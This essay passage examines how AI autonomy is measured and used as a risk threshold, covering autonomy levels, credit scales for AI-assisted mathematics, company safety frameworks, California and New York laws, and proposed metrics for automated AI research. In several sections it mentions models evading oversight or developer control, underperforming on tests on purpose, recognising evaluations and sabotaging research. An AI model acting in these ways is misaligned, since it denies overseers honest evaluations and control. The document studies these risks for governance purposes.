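The 99 ratings average 3.1, so a company that wanted one label for the whole workflow would call it L3, although only 28 of the ratings were L3. Another 41 were L4, and 29 were L1 or L2.

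Even a level assigned to a single task can describe it poorly. The team assigned L3 to data acquisition, although none of the nine contributors had rated it L3. Most had rated it L4, and the rest L1 or L2, perhaps because they had different parts of the task in mind. The team also assigned L3 to model evaluation, which seven of the nine had rated L4. The team describes the assigned levels as consensus judgements informed by the ratings, and discussion may well have corrected some hasty ratings.

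The contributors also graded the same project differently overall: one person's ratings average 3.7 and another's 2.2. Both could be right if they worked with agents in different ways. The contrast between design and operations looks more reliable, because all ratings were L3 or lower for architecture design and L3 or higher for experimentation.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, try to replace such judgements with a measurement. They divide recorded runs of agents into steps and use the number of steps in a task as its complexity, $k$. If $SR(k)$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity $k$ and $H$ is the success rate the user requires, then

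$$\text{autonomy}=\max\{k : SR(k)\ge H\}$$

Suppose an agent's success rates are 95%, 88%, 74%, 82% and 60% for tasks of one to five steps. If the user requires 80%, its autonomy is 4, even though it falls short on three-step tasks. A more cautious rule would stop at the first rate below 80% and give 2. Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble looking up information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks, so such dips seem to happen in practice.

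Counting steps is a rough way to measure complexity. When a language model compared pairs of tasks at neighbouring levels, it judged the task with more steps more complex 82.6% of the time. The count also ignores how much the steps depend on one another, so five tightly linked decisions rank below six independent ones.

The formula measures capability, since no user takes part. It can still help a user decide which tasks to give the agent. If a task is too complex for the agent to reach the required success rate, the user can split it into simpler pieces, though someone then has to combine them.

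The results are also evidence against assigning an agent one autonomy level for all tasks. Even in software engineering, where agents do best, success fell sharply as tasks got more complex, and most fields outside computing, business and office work had hardly any tasks of more than six steps. The study's 43 benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Only 1.4% of the examples concerned management, so a level based on these benchmarks is a poor guide to how an agent would perform in management.

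### Levels for credit in research

Some scales are meant to show readers of research who did the work. Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built the mathematics agent Aletheia, proposed one in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). A letter shows who did the mathematics: H for primarily human, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous AI. A number from 0 to 4 shows how significant the result is, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. They graded one of their own papers, which calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, as A2 because the AI produced all of the mathematics and the result is good enough for a research journal. They warn that level 2 covers the vast majority of professional papers, so an A2 doesn't mean that AI has caught up with mathematicians.

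The letter leaves out several contributions. A result can be rated A even though a person posed the question. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, the result is still rated H, even when the research might not have happened without that conversation. The letter therefore doesn't measure whether the result would have been reached without AI.

It also leaves out the work of finding the correct answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from a collection of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and people graded 200 of its candidate solutions. They judged 137 to be fundamentally flawed and found that only 13 correctly answered the intended question. People graded about 15 candidates for each correct answer, but the solutions they classified were still Level A.

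Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference with AI systems as first authors and reviewers, used percentages instead. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors chose one of four categories for each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running experiments, analysing results, and writing. In category A people did at least 95% of the work, in B they did 50–95%, in C the AI did 50–95%, and in D it did at least 95%. On Google DeepMind's scale, by contrast, "A" means that AI did nearly all the work.

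The categories don't specify what the percentages are of, so two teams that worked the same way could choose different categories. Authors may also have overstated the AI's part, because Agents4Science required the AI to be the primary contributor and limited people to an advisory role.

AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues infer that better papers had more human involvement. They may be right, but only about seven accepted papers were in this group. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between accepted and rejected papers about one time in eight. AI did most of the work at every stage in almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

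### Grading the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he found together with Claude. According to Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting and steered the work towards one in which a pair of ideas might combine, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

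This is C4 on Google DeepMind's scale. Both parties made essential contributions, and the significance is easy to grade because the scale lists the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a landmark result. Someone who thinks Claude would have found the route without Alpöge might prefer A4, but would need counterfactual evidence to show it.

The Agents4Science checklist fits less well. Riemann supplied the hypothesis, but if the hypothesis stage means choosing the approach, B and C are both defensible. Implementation is almost certainly D if measured by lines of code, because Alpöge would have had to write more than 850,000 lines to bring Claude's share below 95%. Data analysis hardly applies to pure mathematics. For the writing stage, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that there was no formal paper yet.

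Both gradings rely on Alpöge's own description. He works for the company that sells Claude, but his own credit is also at stake, so he has reasons both to overstate and to understate Claude's contribution. Feng, Trinh and colleagues suggest publishing such results with a "human-AI interaction card" that lists the main prompts and replies in order. A card for this proof would let other mathematicians see who introduced each idea and judge for themselves how much it mattered.

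### When to use a level

Autonomy levels are most useful to designers. A developer who wants users to be collaborators has to give them a way to take over the work, and a tester can check in minutes whether the system has one.

The levels can also be used to set permissions. The theatre could allow L4 agents to change its website but require L3 or lower for anything that touches customers' accounts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings changed. The move to the box office's computer would therefore require a renewal, even though the user's role stays at L4.

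New users can quickly learn from an autonomy level what they will need to do, as long as the writer names the scale. For example, at the top level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, a researcher still regularly inspects the agent's report and adjusts its priorities. On the five-role scale, that researcher is a consultant and the agent is only L3.

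Comparisons over time are riskier, because a level can stay the same while the human share falls sharply. Suppose an L4 agent asks for approval after every hour of work, and the user spends five minutes on each request. The human share of the time is 7.7%. If its successor, also L4, asks after every 40 hours, the share is 0.2%.

Averaging levels is also no safer than averaging Epoch AI's grades. In the ZGCM Team's ratings, data acquisition averages 3.2 and synthetic data generation 3.1, so AI seems slightly more autonomous in data acquisition. The order reverses if the step from L2 to L3 is twice as large as the others. The first four levels then count as 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the averages become 3.9 and 4.1. The team assigned two tasks to L2, seven to L3 and two to L4, and these counts don't depend on the size of the steps.

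## Using autonomy as a risk threshold

A human share or an autonomy level has consequences only when a rule depends on it, such as "tell the regulator once AI leads half of this work". The condition in such a rule is a risk threshold, and meeting it triggers a safeguard, a report or a halt.

AI developers put such thresholds in their safety frameworks, and lawmakers have borrowed from those frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls them a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

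Many of the thresholds use words such as "automate" and "autonomous", but few depend on how much of the work people do. Most depend on what a model could do, and some on how much difference the model makes.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

The table covers the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

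| Company | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Capability |
| Anthropic | AI progress at "double the rate", plausibly because of automated research | Counterfactual effect, plus the trend |
| Anthropic | AI systems that are "highly relied on", have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage | Observed autonomy and capability |
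| OpenAI | High, cyber: a model automates "end-to-end cyber operations" against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful weaknesses | Capability |
| OpenAI | Critical, cyber: a model develops working attacks on many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Capability |
| OpenAI | High, self-improvement: the effect of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Counterfactual effect |
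| OpenAI | Critical, self-improvement: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Capability, or observed speed |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber: enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | Counterfactual effect |
| Google DeepMind | AI R&D: a model could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | Capability |
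| Google DeepMind | AI R&D: use of the model has made AI progress much faster than in the past | Counterfactual effect |

Anthropic's list has no entry for cyber operations, although the company's own investigators reported the espionage campaign.

Each company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on each risk report and share it with the board. OpenAI's leadership decides after advice from an internal safety group. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a threshold, and its own committees review the results.

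OpenAI used both test results and expert opinion to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had reached only High, according to OpenAI. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a threshold because it makes doubt a reason to act, but the company also needs to know what it will do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version didn't yet specify responses to Critical capabilities. A High rating for cyber does trigger security controls, along with safeguards against misuse when OpenAI releases the model.

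An agent's ability to work alone for a long time doesn't trigger anything in that version. OpenAI listed "long-range autonomy" among the areas for which it was still developing tests and threat descriptions. In October 2024, Anthropic had already changed a similar threshold, for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, so that reaching it would prompt more tests instead of stronger safeguards. Anthropic no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had first set, called for stronger safeguards.

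### How Anthropic met a threshold by forecast

Anthropic's "double the rate" condition shows how hard it is to write a threshold based on counterfactual effect. Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. If computing power and algorithms together used to make AI training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective each year (9 × 9).

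The new pace has to be double the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has revised this wording repeatedly. In February 2026 the policy described compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That phrase could mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

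The July revision addresses a case in which ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but AI keeps it steady. AI would then have doubled progress compared with the counterfactual, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. It wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing process, and a steady pace isn't good evidence of one. This choice is defensible, but it means AI could do a great deal of the research without meeting the threshold.

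The threshold it replaced, which Anthropic had in 2025, was for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. That threshold was no easier to judge. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached it, and its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed".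 In November, Cotra interpreted METR's wider assessment of Anthropic as showing that the company had crossed the threshold by then.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. A threshold set at an exact multiple needs a rule for results that fall just short of it, and Anthropic's threshold doesn't have one.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, the company announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

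A forecast lets a company act before the results come in. Anthropic admits that it has previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders need to see a forecast to check it. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

The immediate consequences were modest. The policy's plans for this stage include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and assessing models' alignment more systematically, but they do not include a pause. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

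If Anthropic meets the AI R&D threshold by forecast, its policy may not require outside review. The policy requires an outsider to review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Read literally, the policy allows the company to meet the threshold even if none of its models has crossed it.

### What the laws measure

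California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
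- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The clause on cyberattacks and other crimes depends on observed autonomy, at least after an incident, and works much like the decision measures. The law also applies inside companies. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that developers describe how they manage risks from internal use, including "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

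New York's legislature passed a similar test in the RAISE Act in June 2025. The test covered a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the Act closer to California's law.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of cyber offence, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". To measure that, they need to estimate how much skill an attacker would need without the model. They must also assess loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and the EU's AI Office oversees compliance.

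None of these texts sets a minimum human share.

### Three approvals in nine hours

Suppose a criminal sends an AI agent to attack the booking system of a large port. The agent works for nine hours and stops three times for approval, and the criminal spends 20 seconds on each request. The port closes for a week and loses $1.2 billion. The human share of the work, measured by time, is 0.2%.

Whether the attack fits California's definition depends on what the criminal did in those 60 seconds, because the clause requires that there be no meaningful oversight. The attack meets that requirement if the criminal clicked without reading the requests, but not if they read each one and could have refused. The port's losses and the human shares by time and by number of steps are the same in both cases. An investigator would need to know what the criminal saw and understood, which is hard to establish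 when the police haven't caught them.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight matters. A court might sensibly decide that a criminal's attention isn't oversight, since oversight is supposed to prevent harm, but the Act's wording doesn't require that conclusion.

If the criminal watches all nine hours and never touches the keyboard, that may count as supervision under California's wording. New York's 2025 wording leads to a different result because it refers to intervention, not supervision, and watching isn't intervention.

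The problem is less serious for a developer planning ahead. SB 53 requires developers to manage foreseeable risks, and a model that can complete the attack with three careless approvals can probably complete it with none. The developer therefore has to consider the unsupervised attack even if a particular criminal would approve some steps. The approvals matter mainly after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether the harm came from a catastrophic risk and needs reporting. A simple fix would be to require a report for any billion-dollar cyberattack in which a model did a substantial part of the work, and to have the report describe any human approvals.

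### Why tie a rule to autonomy at all

The best argument for using autonomy as a risk threshold is that when operations need people, the number of people limits how many can run. Cutting the human hours per operation to a tenth lets the same people run ten times as many. A rule that takes effect before those hours get very low therefore addresses the potential number of operations, which matters to defenders and regulators.

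People can also refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs 50 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The order is carried out 36% of the time. If AI agents replace all but five of the people, it is carried out 90% of the time. The 2% is invented, and real people influence one another. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about AI companies, where automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks on them.

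However, harm can be severe even when a person directs every step, as in several of the break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026. Anthropic's threshold for familiar chemical and biological weapons is sensibly based on whether AI significantly helps people with basic technical training, rather than on autonomy.

Supporters of autonomy thresholds can reply that autonomy should be one trigger among several. SB 53 takes this approach for weapons, where expert-level help from the model is enough, but not for cyberattacks. A billion-dollar cyberattack that people closely directed therefore falls outside the definition unless the model also evaded somebody's control.

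Another weakness is that a company can meet any minimum human share by adding token approvals. Requiring "meaningful" approval helps only if somebody tests it, for example by planting flaws for reviewers to catch, so the rule would also need a minimum catch rate.

Data from real use also arrive late. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time their metrics show a worrying trend, there may be much less time to intervene. They add that automating the last human task could remove the main limit on speed but barely change the metrics.

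The usual remedy is to act early, either on a forecast or when a lower threshold is passed. Anthropic's policy suggests it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences. Lower thresholds are probably better than forecasts because outsiders can check whether the company has passed them.

The hardest objection to answer is that the company subject to the rule usually chooses the denominator, the total work against which the human share is measured. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A regulator could address this by fixing the boundary, the task list and the weights in the rule itself and having an outsider do the grading.

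Outside checks depend on access, though. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped midway through the assessment. Anthropic's policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures. The review doesn't assess whether the company's conclusions were right, so the company could pass it after misjudging a threshold.

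### Capability, observed autonomy and counterfactual effect compared

| | Capability | Observed autonomy | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it triggers | Before wide use, if testers find the ability | After people have handed over the work | After results change, unless the company uses a forecast |
| Who can verify it | Any competent tester with access to the model | Somebody with the logs and access to the staff | Hardly anyone, because it needs internal data and an estimate of what would have happened |
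| How a company can game it | Test weakly, or choose unsuitable tests | Add token approvals, or move work outside the boundary | Choose a convenient baseline, or credit staff and computing power |

Capability thresholds are the easiest to verify, but the test results depend on testers trying hard enough. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. A model might also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI lists as an area for further study.

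Companies don't always use the outside testers available to them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the GPT-5.5 system card named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The paper argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed these risk thresholds, because the companies have a commercial interest in the answer. That seems right for capability, where an outsider can repeat the test, but an independent body assessing counterfactual effect would still depend on the company for most of its evidence.

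The three kinds of threshold can disagree about the same model. Suppose a developer has one of each:

| Threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes 80% of a set of two-week research projects alone | It completes 92 of 100 | Met |
| AI leads at least half of the developer's R&D, by labour hours | AI leads 18%, because staff must direct each stage | Not met |
| AI at least doubles the pace of progress | Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, but the pace without AI is uncertain | Undecided |

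(These figures are all invented.) The last verdict depends on what would have happened without AI. If extra staff and computing power alone would have raised the pace to 1.3 times the old one, AI multiplied it by about 1.5. If new ideas had become so scarce that the pace would have fallen to 0.8 times the old one, AI multiplied it by about 2.4. Under Anthropic's wording, the actual pace of 1.9 times the old one would fall short in both cases, unless the developer expected its next model to make up the difference.

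Each of these verdicts suits a different safeguard, so averaging them would be a mistake. The capability result is a reason to protect the model from theft now, since a thief wouldn't follow the rule that staff must direct each stage. Observed autonomy is the right trigger for hiring more reviewers or checking their work, which the developer may not need to do yet. An estimate of counterfactual effect is most useful for warning a government that AI may soon improve faster than the government can respond. Here the developer should probably report the whole range from 1.5 to 2.4 rather than wait until it is sure.

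### Fourteen metrics and who should see them

A government can't enforce any of these thresholds without data, and companies hold most of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI R&D as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, and rated how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the results are:

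| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on tests of AI R&D | High | Low | Tests are tidier than real research |
| 2. AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the people's skill |
| 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Doesn't show whether AI would try it unprompted |
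| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | Models may recognise a test |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Doesn't show the cause |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Subjective |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate it |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Misses thinking away from the screen |
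| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies define defects differently |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | AI may evade detection |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring changes for other reasons |
| 12. How computing power divides between activities | Moderate to high | High | Companies categorise work differently |
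| 13. Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate | Depends on prices and large training runs |
| 14. What AI may do, and with what approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

Metrics 7, 8 and 14 relate most directly to the human share. For high-stakes decisions, a company could add a short survey to the form staff use to approve a training run. Staff would report whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without much change. To measure how researchers spend their time, software would sort their on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, instructing an AI or reviewing its output.

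The list of permissions takes less work to produce, because companies already have to decide what their agents may do. It is also the metric most like an autonomy level, since it describes what the rules allow rather than what people do.

Metric 13 is easy to calculate, but like any cost-weighted share, it changes with prices even if people do the same share of the work.

Chan and colleagues want companies to start with the metrics that are neglected but feasible. For governments, they recommend confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and they consider metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13 promising candidates. Confidentiality is a reasonable condition for getting the more sensitive data, but industry-wide figures can't support a threshold for individual companies. If AI leads 90% of R&D at one company and 30% at each of three others of the same size, the average is 45%, so a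 50% limit applied to the average would miss the company at 90%.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose that companies grade their level of automation from 0 to 5 for each category of task on a standard list, and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is a good idea because an average grade can hide such a line of research. Companies would also disclose how much computing power agents can use for experiments at their own discretion. They could send this information to the federal government in confidence, or include it in the safety documents that California and New York already require.

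### A model entry

Whoever receives the figures needs enough detail to tell whether two of them are comparable. The developer in the example above could report its observed autonomy like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | All work on training and testing the model from 1 July to 30 September, including planning; sales and customer support excluded |
| Measure | Labour hours in tasks that people lead, divided by labour hours in all tasks, using the task list and hour estimates fixed in January |
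| Human share and range | 82%; between 75% and 87% after allowing for grading errors |
| Rater | Another company's AI model graded 4,000 tasks; two outside engineers regraded 300 of them without seeing its grades |
| Unseen work | Unrecorded conversations; agents on two test clusters that kept no logs |
| Threshold | Stronger oversight if the human share is 50% or less |

Work that the entry doesn't cover could change the conclusion. If the agents on the test clusters did two thirds as much work as the entry covers, and led all of it, the human share would be 49%.
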